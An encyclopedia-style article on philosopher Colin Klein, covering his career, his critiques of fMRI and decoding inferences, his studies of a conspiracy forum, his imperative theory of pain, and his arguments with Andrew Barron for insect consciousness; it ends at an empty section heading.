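# Colin Klein: career and work on pain, insect consciousness and AI consciousness

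## Career and research on the methods of brain science

Colin Klein is a philosopher of mind and neuroscience at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He has argued that a pain is a command from the body to protect one of its parts. With the neurobiologist Andrew Barron, he has also argued that insects are conscious. Writers on artificial intelligence cite him mainly for two influential papers he co-wrote on how to look for consciousness in AI systems. He came to that question from the philosophy of neuroscience, particularly the problem of what brain measurements can establish about a mind.

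Two terms recur in his work. Phenomenal consciousness means having any experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature in question. Someone with a toothache is phenomenally conscious, while a thermostat registers the temperature and presumably feels nothing. A creature might have experience with very little intelligence or self-knowledge. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. If this is true, a silicon chip could in principle be conscious in the way a brain is; otherwise, a machine might reproduce every computation in a human brain and still feel nothing. Someone who accepts the view still has to work out which computations are the right ones.

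### Education, posts and grants

Klein took his first degree at Franklin and Marshall College in Pennsylvania and his doctorate at Princeton University. His first job was at the University of Illinois at Chicago, according to a biographical note on the Cognitive Neuroscience of Religion website. He then spent a year as a visiting research fellow at ANU's Centre for Consciousness before moving to Macquarie University in Sydney. At Macquarie he was a senior lecturer and held a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council (ARC), according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Colin Klein*. He was also an associate investigator at an ARC centre for the study of cognition and its disorders. In the APA Blog's *APA Member Interview*, he named his 2015 book on pain, *What the Body Commands*, as his favourite of his own writings. He said it was the sort of work he loved doing, "combining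 philosophy and careful reading of empirical work."

Some of the dates are uncertain. A draft Wikipedia article, which the site's editors declined, says Klein received his doctorate in 2007, moved to ANU in 2018 and became a full professor in 2020. The doctorate date is unconfirmed. The other two are at least consistent with his publications, which list him at Macquarie in September 2017 and at ANU in November 2019. An author's note to Klein, Clutton and Dunn's *Don't just blame echo chambers*, an article for general readers about research he published that November, lists him as an associate professor. By October 2023 ANU was calling him professor.

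Klein won two ARC Discovery grants that month, which the ANU School of Philosophy announced in *Prof. Colin Klein Awarded Two Prestigious ARC Discovery Grants* (2023). One, of $435,598, is for a project with Barron on finding equivalence between natural and artificial intelligences. The other, of $478,013, is for work on trust and distrust in social networks with Mark Alfano, who is also at Macquarie. Klein belongs to ANU's Centre for Philosophy of the Sciences and to Humanising Machine Intelligence, a university project on AI and ethics. He also co-edited *Mind Design III* (2023), the latest edition of an anthology on philosophy and artificial intelligence. In his researcher profile, *Colin Klein*, he lists his main fields as the philosophy of neuroscience and the philosophy of AI.

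### What a brain image shows

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which rise and fall with the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner divides the brain into a grid of small boxes, called voxels, and records a signal from each one repeatedly while a volunteer performs a task. To make the familiar picture of a grey brain with glowing patches, a researcher runs a significance test on every voxel. The test yields a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as these if the task made no difference to that voxel's signal (the null hypothesis). The researcher chooses a threshold, and software colours the voxels whose p-values fall below it. The picture is therefore a map of test results, and the areas left grey may still have been active during the task.

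Klein's article "Images Are Not the Evidence in Neuroimaging" (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2010) concerns the inference from a neuroimaging map to a claim about what a brain region does. Haueis (2012), in *The fuzzy brain. Vagueness and mapping connectivity of the human cerebral cortex*, draws on Klein's article to explain the reasoning. The brain is a "causally dense" system, in which almost every neuron has at least a weak causal connection to almost every other. A task that changes activity in one place will therefore change it at least slightly nearly everywhere. This makes the null hypothesis of no effect strictly false for practically every voxel, so a researcher learns nothing new by rejecting it.

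With enough data, even a tiny effect can become statistically significant. Suppose that a task shifts the average signal in a voxel by a twentieth of a standard deviation. With *n* independent measurements of the shift, the test statistic is roughly *z* = 0.05 × √*n*, and a result counts as significant at the conventional 0.05 level when *z* exceeds 1.96. Increasing the number of measurements from 100 to 10,000 raises *z* from about 0.5 to about 5, so the voxel passes the threshold even though the effect is the same size.

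There is also no principled place to put the threshold. If it is set at 0.05, a voxel with a p-value of 0.049 counts as active and its neighbour at 0.051 does not, although the statistics change only gradually between them. Klein, as quoted by Haueis, says that any cut-off "inevitably creates artificially sharp barriers" between active and inactive regions. Neuroscientists already know this, and Haueis opens with a warning from the imaging researchers Rebecca Saxe, Matthew Brett and Nancy Kanwisher that the crisp edges on activation maps depend on the choice of threshold. Causal density is a further problem, which a stricter threshold does not solve. If a reading task also makes volunteers a little more alert, every region that responds to alertness will change during the task, some of them strongly, and those changes need not have anything to do with reading.

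In *Severe Tests in Neuroimaging* (2014), Aktunç replies to philosophers who doubt that imaging can teach us much about cognition. The reply draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of statistical evidence, on which data support a hypothesis only if it has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would very probably have failed had it been false. An experimenter who follows Mayo asks how large an effect the data warrant, as well as whether it differs from zero. This solves the problem of voxels that reach significance merely because someone collected more data. It helps less in the alertness case, where the effect is real and may be large. There the experimenter needs a comparison task that is just as arousing but involves no reading, which significance testing alone cannot supply. The severity of the test then depends on how well the two tasks match in everything else.

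Others have taken the weakness as a reason to use the scanner differently. *Meeting the brain on its own terms* contrasts fMRI with an instrument such as a thermometer, which takes a few readings along one dimension. An fMRI session yields hundreds or thousands of measurements for each of thousands of voxels. Such an instrument may be better suited to exploring the brain than to testing one hypothesis about one spot.

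In *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, a paper from his Illinois years, Klein proposes assigning functions to brain regions relative to context, so that the same region can do different jobs in different settings. He starts from the fact that a single region takes part in many mental functions, which makes activity there weak support for any theory about which mental process is under way. The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston had suggested finding, for each region, one abstract description that fits everything it does. Klein doubts that such descriptions would interest anyone studying cognition. To take an invented example, "combines signals over time" might describe a region's part in both speech and movement without explaining either.

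### Decoding and the use of information

By the time Klein reached Macquarie, many imaging researchers had moved on from asking whether a brain region is active to asking what information its activity carries. Their main tool is multivariate pattern analysis, or "decoding". The older method averages the signal over a whole region, which discards the pattern within it that decoding uses. If a region contains 200 voxels, each moment of activity is a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Researchers use a computer program called a classifier to find a boundary between the points recorded while a volunteer saw, say, faces and those recorded while the volunteer saw houses. Most use a linear classifier, which multiplies each voxel's signal by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. They set the weights with one part of the data and test them on the rest. If the classifier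 does better than chance on the test data, the pattern contains information about the two conditions.

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) accept that conclusion but criticize the next inference, which they call the decoder's dictum. It holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays its role in the system because of that information. A footprint in mud carries information about shoe size, but it isn't a representation in this sense because nothing in the mud uses that information.

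The dictum is based on a common model in which a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. If the classifier can extract a piece of information in one step, so could a single neuron that received the same pattern. The classifier therefore serves as a proxy for the rest of the brain. Researchers who reason this way are already wary of more powerful, non-linear classifiers, because they think these can extract information that no neuron could. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it too.

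A made-up case with two voxels, A and B, shows how a classifier can decode information that the brain doesn't use. When a volunteer sees a grating that tilts left, A has a signal of 4 and B a signal of 2. When the grating tilts right, A has 2 and B has 4. Suppose the next stage of the brain adds the two signals. The sum is 6 in both cases, so the tilt has no effect on later processing. A classifier that can learn any weights learns to subtract B from A. It gets +2 for left and −2 for right, so it is correct every time. Both procedures are linear and equally biologically plausible. They differ only in their weights, and the classifier's success doesn't show which weights the brain uses.

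Something similar seems to happen in real data. The primary visual cortex, or V1, represents the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode orientation from its activity. But the columns of cells that code for orientation are about 2 mm across in humans, and a typical voxel is larger than that, so the voxels should blur the columns together. Researchers disagree about why decoding still works. The voxels may sample the columns unevenly, or the classifier may be using large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field or activity at the edges of the stimulus. So even in a region known to represent orientation, researchers cannot tell whether the classifier is using the brain's own code.

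Choosing the brain region with the most accurate decoding would mislead a researcher studying motion. Most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion, so an experimenter who trusted decoding would expect better results from V5/MT+. But Seymour and colleagues, whose experiment *Decoding the Brain* discusses, got 86% accuracy in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+. Later work traced the difference to a bias in how the early visual areas respond to direction, which is absent from MT+.

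Failure to decode is no safer a guide. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain patches of cortex strongly represent the identity of a face, but when Dubois and colleagues applied decoding to fMRI data from the same patches they could not recover it. One can put both problems in terms of probability. How strongly a successful decoding supports a claim of representation depends on the ratio

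P(decoding succeeds | the region represents the information) ÷ P(decoding succeeds | it does not).

Greedy classifiers raise the ratio's denominator, and coarse measurement lowers its numerator. The closer the ratio comes to 1, the less a researcher learns from the result. Nobody has a general estimate of either figure, which is a reason to doubt the dictum's claim that decoding provides "strong" evidence. Ritchie and colleagues allow that decoding can still add to a case that other evidence supports.

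*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation by another group that supports the same conclusion. The researchers decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This worked even though the two notations are different codes, because one maps systematically onto the other.

Ritchie and colleagues anticipate doubts that any working scientist believes the dictum, and they respond with quotations. One is a definition by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit, on which a property counts as "explicitly represented" if it can be read out by a linear combination of neural activities. Kriegeskorte's later position is closer to that of Ritchie and colleagues. In a review of encoding and decoding that was not written as a reply to Klein, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) tie representation to the function that a pattern of activity serves. If both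 sides agree that representation depends on function, the remaining question is how to demonstrate that function in practice.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that linking decodable information to behaviour gives better evidence that the brain uses it, but still not enough. Williams and colleagues, for example, had volunteers tell shapes apart and could decode shape category from two visual areas. Only the lateral occipital cortex carried decodable information on correct trials but not on mistaken ones, which suggests that only this area's information guided the answers. But a region can carry information that correlates with the information the brain uses, in a format that later stages can't use. V1 activity, for instance, predicts whether a person is experiencing a certain visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation.

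Ritchie and colleagues ask instead for a psychological model that explains how the structure of the neural patterns produces the behaviour. Signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual judgement, predicts that people answer faster when the evidence lies further from the decision boundary. Carlson and Ritchie measured how far each pattern of brain activity lay from the classifier's boundary and found that greater distance did go with faster responses. The layout of the neural patterns therefore predicts reaction times, which the classifier was not trained on. Ritchie and colleagues rightly present this as a promising direction and not as proof, because a region could copy the layout of another region that actually drives the behaviour, and its patterns would then predict reaction times equally well. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to interfere with the region and see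 whether the behaviour changes.

### Conspiracy theories and online networks

Klein has also done empirical work on how people come to engage with conspiracy theories. In *Topic Modeling Reveals Distinct Interests within an Online Conspiracy Forum*, Klein, Clutton and Polito sorted eight years of comments on the Reddit forum r/conspiracy, 2.2 million in all, by subject. The users were more varied than the stereotype of someone who sees one plot behind everything, as the researchers reported in The Conversation's *Online conspiracy theorists are more diverse and ordinary than most assume*. In *Pathways to conspiracy*, Klein, Clutton and Dunn (2019) then studied what such users were like before they joined the forum. They paired each of 15,370 users who went on to post in r/conspiracy with a user who had first posted in the same Reddit forum within 24 hours but never posted in r/conspiracy,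 and compared only comments from before the first r/conspiracy post. The future conspiracy posters already used more words about crime, stealing and law, with differences of about 0.4 standard deviations, and fewer about friends. They did not use noticeably more language of fear or anger, contrary to theories that treat conspiracy belief as an outlet for negative emotion. They were also over-represented in political forums by 2.4 to 1, though they wrote much as their matched partners did there. Klein and his co-authors read this as self-selection, with people "seeking out sympathetic communities", as Klein put it in the ANU press release *Study shows there's nothing wacky about conspiracy theorists* (2019), and not just absorbing whatever is around them. The design suits that conclusion because both members of each pair started in the same forum, but the study is observational and cannot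 show what caused them to diverge. It also covers only people who post, who may differ considerably from those who quietly agree with a conspiracy theory when a pollster asks.

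## The theory that pain is a command

Pain tracks damage poorly, though many theories treat it as a signal of damage. It can begin before an injury, as when a hand gets too close to a fire, and it can outlast an injury or occur without one. People with serious wounds sometimes feel nothing until much later. Yet people who cannot feel pain die young. Klein argues that the usual cause is "the combined weight of repeated, trivial, but unhealed" damage rather than a dramatic accident (quoted in David Bain's 2017 *Review of Klein, Colin. What the Body Commands*). Someone who feels no pain in a sprained ankle keeps walking on it, so it doesn't heal.

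Klein's theory, imperativism, is that a pain is a command to protect a part of the body while it recovers. He concludes that pain exists to make us do this, and he thinks a command works better than a report for that purpose. If you and a friend are carrying a sofa and something goes wrong, "Drop your end!" is more useful than a description of the problem. Klein first published the theory in *An Imperative Theory of Pain* (2007) and revised it in his 2015 book, *What the Body Commands*. Emily Underwood-Lee (2016) found the book's argument rigorous and witty. Bain, who has criticized the theory since 2011, called the book "lovely".

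Bain doubts that recovery is pain's main purpose, because someone who jumps out of a scalding shower is avoiding an injury rather than recovering from one. Klein can reply that a command to protect the skin covers both cases. But then the early deaths of people who can't feel pain are evidence only that pain helps with recovery, since those deaths come from injuries that never heal.

### The sprained ankle

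On Klein's theory, the ache of a sprained ankle is a command from your body, addressed to you, to keep the ankle from bearing weight. You obey by staying off it. In The Brains Blog's *Imperativism* (2015), the first of several posts about the book, he gives the general form of such commands:

Keep B from E (with priority P)!

B is a part of the body, E is a type of action, and P is how much the command matters compared with other things. For the sprain, B is the ankle and E is bearing weight. For a burned arm, B is a patch of skin and E is contact.

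A command has satisfaction conditions, whereas a statement has truth conditions. You can carry out "Close the door!" or fail to, but the command can't be true or false. It does presuppose that there is a door. Klein uses this to explain phantom pain, which amputees feel in a missing limb. Such a pain seems mistaken, yet many people think pains can't be wrong. Klein compares it to "Close the door!" said in a room without a door, which is misleading but not false.

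The main rival view is that a pain represents part of the body as damaged or disordered, and that this representation can be true or false. Most other imperativists keep part of this view by combining a command with a description. Klein thinks a pain is only a command. When his lower back hurts during a set of deadlifts, he often can't tell whether he is injured, about to be injured or just tired, but he has no doubt that he should stop.

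In 2007 Klein held that a pain is an order to stop what you are doing. Bain (2011), in *The Imperative View of Pain*, objected that an ankle can go on aching just as before after you have taken your weight off it, when there is nothing left to stop. An order to protect the ankle avoids this problem, because you can go on obeying it for weeks. Bain also asked whether the pains of childbirth command the mother to avoid contractions. In a later post in The Brains Blog's *Imperativism* series, Klein gave a general answer to awkward cases, which is that a plausible command is always available. On his view, a headache is a command to protect your head. Obeying it may do no good, but he explains this by saying that any evolved system sometimes misfires. The answer is consistent, but if you can always find a command that fits a pain, finding one is weak evidence that pains are commands.

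### Intensity, location and quality

A theory on which pain represents damage has an easy account of intensity, since damage comes in degrees. Klein and Martínez, in *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, find degrees in commands instead. "Clean your room!" and "Clean your room, and the sooner the better!" are satisfied in exactly the same possible worlds, namely those where you clean the room. They differ because the second also ranks those worlds, with the early cleanings on top. The content of a command is therefore a pair

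⟨W, ≽⟩

where W is the set of worlds in which you carry it out and ≽ is a ranking of all possible worlds, including those in which you obey some other command instead.

They model the intensity of commands on Autovon, a Cold War American military telephone network on which callers could give each call a level of precedence. An "immediate" call should go through at the expense of a "routine" one but give way to a "flash" call. In the simplest case, one command is more intense than another if both commands rank obeying the first and disobeying the second above doing the opposite. Suppose you have a sprained ankle and a sore wrist, and leaning on a stick would spare the ankle but strain the wrist. The ankle pain is more intense if both commands rank sparing the ankle above sparing the wrist.

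The philosopher Adam Pautz had asked what difference between two commands could make one pain twice as bad as another. Klein and Martínez answer that the difference lies in trade-offs: if one command ranks its own fulfilment as equal to $10 and another ranks its own as equal to $20, the second pain is twice as intense. Nothing in the body has to double, which fits the fact that pain from a single injury rises and falls during the day. But this account gives an ordinary ache a very elaborate content. Two commands that each rank their own fulfilment first can't be compared this way, so a mild pain has to include its own lower rank. Klein and Martínez reply that complexity is no objection to a model of content, and that patterns of neural firing might approximate the ranking.

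The theory has more trouble explaining a pain's location and quality. Klein says a pain feels as if it is in your hand because your hand is what you are commanded to protect, which depends on the pain directing your attention and care there. Bain replies that hunger makes us attend to our mouths, but we don't feel hunger in the mouth. Klein explains quality by treating a sharp pain as a command to pull the hand away quickly and a dull ache as a command to treat it gingerly. That is plausible for sharp and dull pains, but Bain asks how the theory would distinguish burning from stinging. The commands would have to specify actions in very fine detail, which would leave little room for the deliberation about how to obey that Klein thinks pain allows.

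### Hunger, thirst and the authority of the body

Klein groups pain with hunger, thirst, itch, breathlessness and the need to urinate as what he calls homeostatic sensations. Each one motivates an action that keeps some bodily condition within safe limits. In his view, hunger is a command to eat and thirst is a command to drink. These sensations are more flexible than reflexes. In Klein's example on The Brains Blog, you are hungrier than you are thirsty, but a lion is at the berries, so you drink at the river first and come back later. You can delay eating, but you can't simply decide to stop being motivated by hunger.

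He also has a test for telling commands from reports, which he developed with Martínez from work on signalling by the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. A signal is a command if its causes vary but one kind of action suits them all, and a report if its cause is always much the same but the best response depends on the situation. An itch is a command because it can have many causes and scratching helps with each. The sight of a river is a report because it has one cause, but you might respond by drinking, swimming or turning back. Pain fits the pattern of a command, since it can come from a burn, a sprain or tired muscles, and in each case you should protect the affected part of the body.

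The test depends on how one groups causes and actions. Snatching a hand from a flame and favouring an ankle for a month have little in common except that both protect the body. A defender of the rival view could likewise say that a burn and a sprain are both damage. Klein complains that his opponents rely on vague words such as "disturbance" to unify the causes of pain, but "protect" may be nearly as vague. A physical therapist who commented on the post asked whether back pain commands rest or rehabilitation exercises, since rest can help make pain chronic. Klein replied that he was mostly thinking of pain's immediate effects.

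Klein also has to explain why anyone obeys. Bain points out that a five-year-old can order you to bed without giving you any urge to go. Drawing on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, Klein answers that you accept your body as an authority, much as a citizen accepts the state, and so treat its commands as reasons to act. Another commenter objected that pain looks more like a shove than an order, because a soldier can reason his way out of accepting an order, whereas someone running from a wolf on a bad ankle will limp whatever he thinks. Klein replied that we accept the body's authority because we care about our bodies, and that this care comes before reflection and we can't easily argue ourselves out of it.

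Bain sees a dilemma in the idea of accepting the body's authority. If acceptance is just a disposition to obey, it doesn't explain why we obey. If it means treating commands as reasons, it may be too sophisticated for infants and animals, whose pains clearly motivate them. Klein's appeal to care that comes before reflection offers a way out, since an infant might care about its body without having any idea of a reason. But then care explains much of what the theory had used commands to explain.

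### Pain and unpleasantness

Klein denies that pain moves us simply because it feels bad. In *Pain vs Suffering*, a post on The Brains Blog, he describes shifting in his chair because of a slight pain in the buttock that doesn't make him suffer. Mild hunger likewise gets people to eat without being unpleasant. He adds that pain in an ankle motivates you to protect the ankle, whereas suffering motivates you to get rid of the pain, perhaps by taking morphine, which would let you keep exercising and make the injury worse.

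Klein tentatively suggests that suffering is a second command, in which you command yourself not to have the pain. The same account could cover being painfully hungry or painfully lonely, with a different sensation as the target. Martínez (2010), in *Imperative Content and the Painfulness of Pain*, uses a command to explain why pain is unpleasant, but his command is to end the bodily damage. A pill that removes the pain and leaves the damage therefore satisfies Klein's second command but not the command Martínez describes.

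Bain thinks even mild pains are unpleasant, though only mildly. He also asks why we should find a command unpleasant, when many urges are neutral or even enjoyable. Klein concedes that a command directed at a sensation is no more evaluative than any other command, so his account may not capture what is bad about suffering. It also seems to imply that a creature unable to direct commands at its own sensations could be in pain without suffering. Klein said in 2015 that he still had to think about how his view applied to animals and very young children.

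### Pain asymbolia

The hardest cases for Klein's theory are pains that don't seem to motivate at all. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage usually involving the insula, say they feel pain but do nothing about it. Bain (2014) reviews the case reports in *Pains that Don't Hurt*. The neurologist Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients in 1988. None winced or pulled away from pinpricks and other painful stimuli, although their heart rates rose and they sweated normally. Some asymbolics smile or laugh during such tests.

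The philosopher Nikola Grahek, whose book made the condition well known in his field, concluded that normal pain has a sensory part and a motivating part, and that these patients have lost the second. If he is right, Klein is wrong, because Klein holds that pain is a single state that motivates by its nature. But asymbolics ignore other threats too. They don't react when someone comes at them with a hammer or a knife, and one patient recognized the horn of an approaching lorry but didn't move and was nearly run over. Losing part of pain cannot explain why they ignore these threats. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that asymbolics have lost the capacity to care about their bodily integrity. Their pains still command them, but they no longer accept the authority behind the commands.

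Klein had felt something similar. At 13 he badly fractured an ankle, and after a shot of morphine the pain was still there but seemed to have nothing to do with him. He didn't care much about the coming surgery either. He therefore predicts that pain will fail to motivate a person only when their relation to their body has broken down more generally.

Bain accepts that asymbolics lack this kind of care, but asks why that should stop pain from motivating them. In 2014 he argued that Klein had no answer, since a command to take weight off an ankle is not about caring for it. On Bain's own view, an unpleasant pain represents damage as bad. If you don't care about an orchid, you can believe that a drought is damaging it, but the damage won't strike you as bad. In the same way, someone who doesn't care about his body can feel that it is damaged without the damage seeming bad, so the pain is neither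 unpleasant nor motivating.

Klein can answer with the book's account of authority, in which the body's commands count because we care about the body. In his 2017 review, Bain raises two further problems. Klein explains suffering partly by natural selection and by pain's association with negative emotions, so it is unclear why asymbolics don't still command themselves to be rid of their pains. And if a pain's felt location depends on where a person's care goes, asymbolics' pains should have no location, but there is no evidence of this. Another difficulty is that, in the early case reports, at least one patient still got thirsty and drank. If thirst is also a command, that patient had not rejected the body's authority altogether. Klein can say that only the care relevant to pain is missing, as Bain does when he faces the same case, but a partial loss of authority is a more complicated idea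 than a total one.

Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind argued in 2024 that asymbolics may not be in pain. Cases are few, many patients have trouble with language, and some said that a pinprick didn't hurt. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, agree that the evidence is rare and ambiguous but deny that this settles the matter, since some patients have no language problem and call what they feel pain. Griffith and Kind also find a contradiction in saying that pain has two essential parts and that asymbolics, who lack one, are in pain. Duval and Klein answer that biological kinds often have typical features that some members lack; for example, a person who has no kidneys and is on dialysis is still human. Their answer also defends Grahek's reading, which Klein rejects.

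Klein and Grahek disagree partly about how to classify asymbolia. In *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome*, Klein and Duval (2023) trace the question to the nineteenth century, when German neurologists looked for specific deficits caused by brain lesions and French neurologists described clusters of symptoms. If asymbolia is a specific deficit, a single well-documented patient could be enough to show that sensation and motivation can occur separately. If it is the extreme end of a wider loss of concern for the body, as Klein thinks, then more common conditions become relevant, such as pain felt under morphine and depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from oneself. Klein and Duval cite an estimate that as many as 70% of people experience depersonalization at least once. That would give Klein far more cases to work with, but the estimate doesn't show how many of those people were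 in pain at the time, or whether they stopped minding it.

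## The case for consciousness in insects

In 2016, a year after Klein's book on pain came out, he and Andrew Barron published two papers arguing that insects have phenomenal consciousness. Barron studies the honey bee brain at Macquarie University. He and Klein mean only basic experience, which human infants probably have too, without any reflection on it.

They set out the neuroscience in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). A second paper, Klein and Barron's *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016), restated the argument and drew 19 commentaries. Hill (2016), in *Insects*, one of the critical ones, reduces it to two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

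1. In humans and other vertebrates, certain kinds of activity in the midbrain are enough for experience.
2. The insect brain works like the vertebrate midbrain in every respect that matters for experience.
3. So insects probably have experience.

### Merker's theory and the insect brain

The first premise comes from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. Most researchers look for consciousness in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but Merker looks beneath it, in the midbrain and neighbouring structures. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, such as colour, but no single part of it seems necessary for having any experience. Damage to the midbrain can have far more drastic effects, and many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex. Merker also drew on reports about children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cortex missing. They turn towards things,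 and they seem to recognize their siblings and respond to them with emotion.

Merker argues that the midbrain solves two problems for a moving animal. When the animal turns its head, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and its brain has to work out that the animal moved, not the world. The brain also has to decide what to do next, given what is nearby and what the body needs. In Merker's view, the midbrain solves both problems with a single model of the animal in its surroundings, weighted by the animal's current needs. An animal with such a model has a perspective on the world, which Merker takes to be what makes experience possible.

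For the second premise, Klein and Barron match the parts of this system with parts of the insect brain that do similar work.

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain | Central complex |
| Tracking the body's needs | Hypothalamus and associated nuclei | Small clusters of neurons that adjust the activity of others |
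| Learning what things are worth | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Settling competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, where the other pathways meet |

A honey bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, while a human's has 86 billion. Klein and Barron argue that the brain's organization matters, not its number of neurons, as long as it has enough to perform the necessary functions. The human nucleus accumbens, which helps to process reward, is bigger than an entire bee brain, yet bees do similar processing with a handful of neurons.

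Merker himself had excluded insects in 2007, because he thought that local nerve centres along an insect's body chose its movements. Klein and Barron call that view outdated, since a small lesion near the central complex can leave an insect unable to act of its own accord. In a 2016 commentary, *Insects join the consciousness fray*, Merker accepted that insects are plausible candidates for consciousness, which he compared to DNA replication, a process that works the same way on short strands and long ones. If all this is right, experience is very old, since both vertebrates and arthropods seem to have had such control systems in the Cambrian period, around 500 million years ago.

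### Doubts about the midbrain

The first premise is the weaker one. Hill points out that most of Merker's evidence shows at best that the midbrain is necessary for experience, not that it is sufficient. To show that it is sufficient, Merker needs people who are conscious without a working cortex, so his argument depends heavily on the children with hydranencephaly. Hill thinks their behaviour is too simple to be good evidence of consciousness. Their expressions of emotion, for example, might come from unconscious needs and serve to get care from parents.

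Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) examine the evidence from brain damage in more detail in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*. The children keep varying amounts of cortex, which may still work. Merker recorded impressions of five of them, but he didn't analyse their brain scans or test their senses systematically. The effects of lesions also count against his view. Removing the superior colliculus from rodents and primates has only modest effects on conscious vision, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind.

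Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they do better than chance when asked to guess what is there. Their midbrains are intact, so a working midbrain doesn't seem to be enough for visual experience.

Klein and Barron answered the blindsight objection in their reply to the commentaries, *Insect consciousness* (2016). They distinguish the capacity to have any experience from the contents of experience at a given time. The cortex supplies much of the content in humans, so a person who loses visual cortex loses visual content but is still conscious of sounds, aches and much else. The distinction also accounts for the colliculus lesions, but it makes the theory harder to test. If losing one sense never counts against the theory, the relevant evidence has to come from people who may have no experience at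 all, and they can't tell anyone whether they do.

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) turns this into a general objection to resting the case for insects on a single contested theory. He also questions one of Klein and Barron's sources, a study that scanned people as they came round from anaesthesia. He points out that the anterior cingulate, part of the cortex, was active as well as the midbrain. The researchers also took opening the eyes on command as the sign of returning consciousness, but unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands. Klein and Barron say that the cortical activity was slight and that damage to the anterior cingulate doesn't usually abolish consciousness. This answers Birch's point about the cortex but not his point about responses to commands.

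Birch thinks any theory will run into the same problem, which he calls the dilemma of demandingness. Researchers have good evidence that a healthy human brain, which can broadcast information to systems for speech, planning and memory, is enough for consciousness, because people can report what they experience. But no other animal has that whole system, and the human evidence doesn't show which parts of it an animal could do without. Many animals do meet Merker's condition, though the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from people who can't give such reports.

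Klein and Barron accept that current evidence can't settle the role of the cortex. They are drawn to a suggestion by Mallatt and his co-author Todd Feinberg that the mammalian cortex took over work that older structures once did alone. That would explain why cortical damage affects humans so much, and it would imply nothing about insects. But it would mean that the human midbrain may no longer be enough for experience. If it isn't, the first premise is false of humans, who supply most of the evidence for it.

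Key and colleagues' theory is that a brain has experience only if it predicts its own sensory processing, with one predictive model monitoring another. They find no wiring in the fruit fly that could do this and conclude that fruit flies can't feel pain, though they add that they haven't proved insects lack experience and that their model may be deficient. Klein and Barron objected to an earlier version in 2016, arguing that the insect brain does summarize its sensory signals and feed the results back. Birch's complaint applies here too, because the argument that fruit flies can't feel pain also depends on one disputed theory.

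### How a bee decides what to do

Klein and Barron then made their account more general. In a blog post, *New work* (2025), Klein says they had long seen room for a computational theory that would include Merker's as one instance. They published this theory that November in *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025).

The theory starts from conflicts between needs. If hunger, thirst and pain are commands from the body, an animal will often get commands it can't obey at the same time. Choosing which to act on is called action selection. Klein and Barron had already said in 2016 that they thought insects obviously feel pain, at least as a prompt to protect the body, so pain would be among the things an insect has to weigh.

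A foraging bee has to find nectar or pollen, save energy, avoid predators and get home. A fixed order of priorities would be too rigid, because the value of a flower depends on how hungry the bee is and what the colony lacks. Food also pays off only when she gets back to the hive, and each move changes what she can do afterwards. Klein and Barron model her task as a type of Markov decision process, in which an animal in state *s* takes an action *a*, gets some reward and ends up in a new state. Since the bee has several needs, each action has a list of values:

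Q(*s*, *a*) = (Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

Here Q₁ is the reward, both immediate and later, that she can expect for her first need if she takes the action. Q₂ is the same for her second need, and so on.

The bee has to correct for her own movement before she can work out these values. A gust can push her sideways, and every turn shifts the image of the flowers across her eyes. When an insect turns, its brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict how the image will shift, and cancels out that shift. The central complex uses the corrected signals to hold a heading, which it can do even when the insect briefly loses sight of its landmark.

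An insect also has to combine its senses. Its eyes, its antennae and the system that controls its movements use different coordinates, so its brain has to relate them to one another. Klein and Barron say the result only has to let the insect compare what it perceives with what it can do, and needn't be a map or an inner picture.

The mushroom bodies are the main brain structures that process needs and learned values. Small groups of neurons signal the state of the body and the arrival of rewards, and the mushroom bodies use these signals to learn which things are worth approaching. In fruit flies, hunger changes the output of the mushroom bodies so that food smells attract only a hungry fly. Computer modelling suggests that the mushroom bodies could also link a long series of actions to a reward at the end, as a bee must do if nectar is rewarding only once it is in the hive. The central complex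 steers the insect towards or away from an object partly based on what the mushroom bodies have learned about it.

The result is a list of values for each available action. A later process picks one action, and what happens next updates the values. Klein and Barron's theory is about the stage before the choice. They leave open how the choice works, and it may differ between animals. They think a single process, which they call a phenomenal interface, corrects for movement, combines the senses and assigns value, because these tasks all depend on one another. They say the central complex and the mushroom bodies together form this interface in insects. Their evidence comes from flies, bees, ants and dragonflies as well as from models, so it supports the separate parts better than the claim that they make up one process.

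### How a point of view arises

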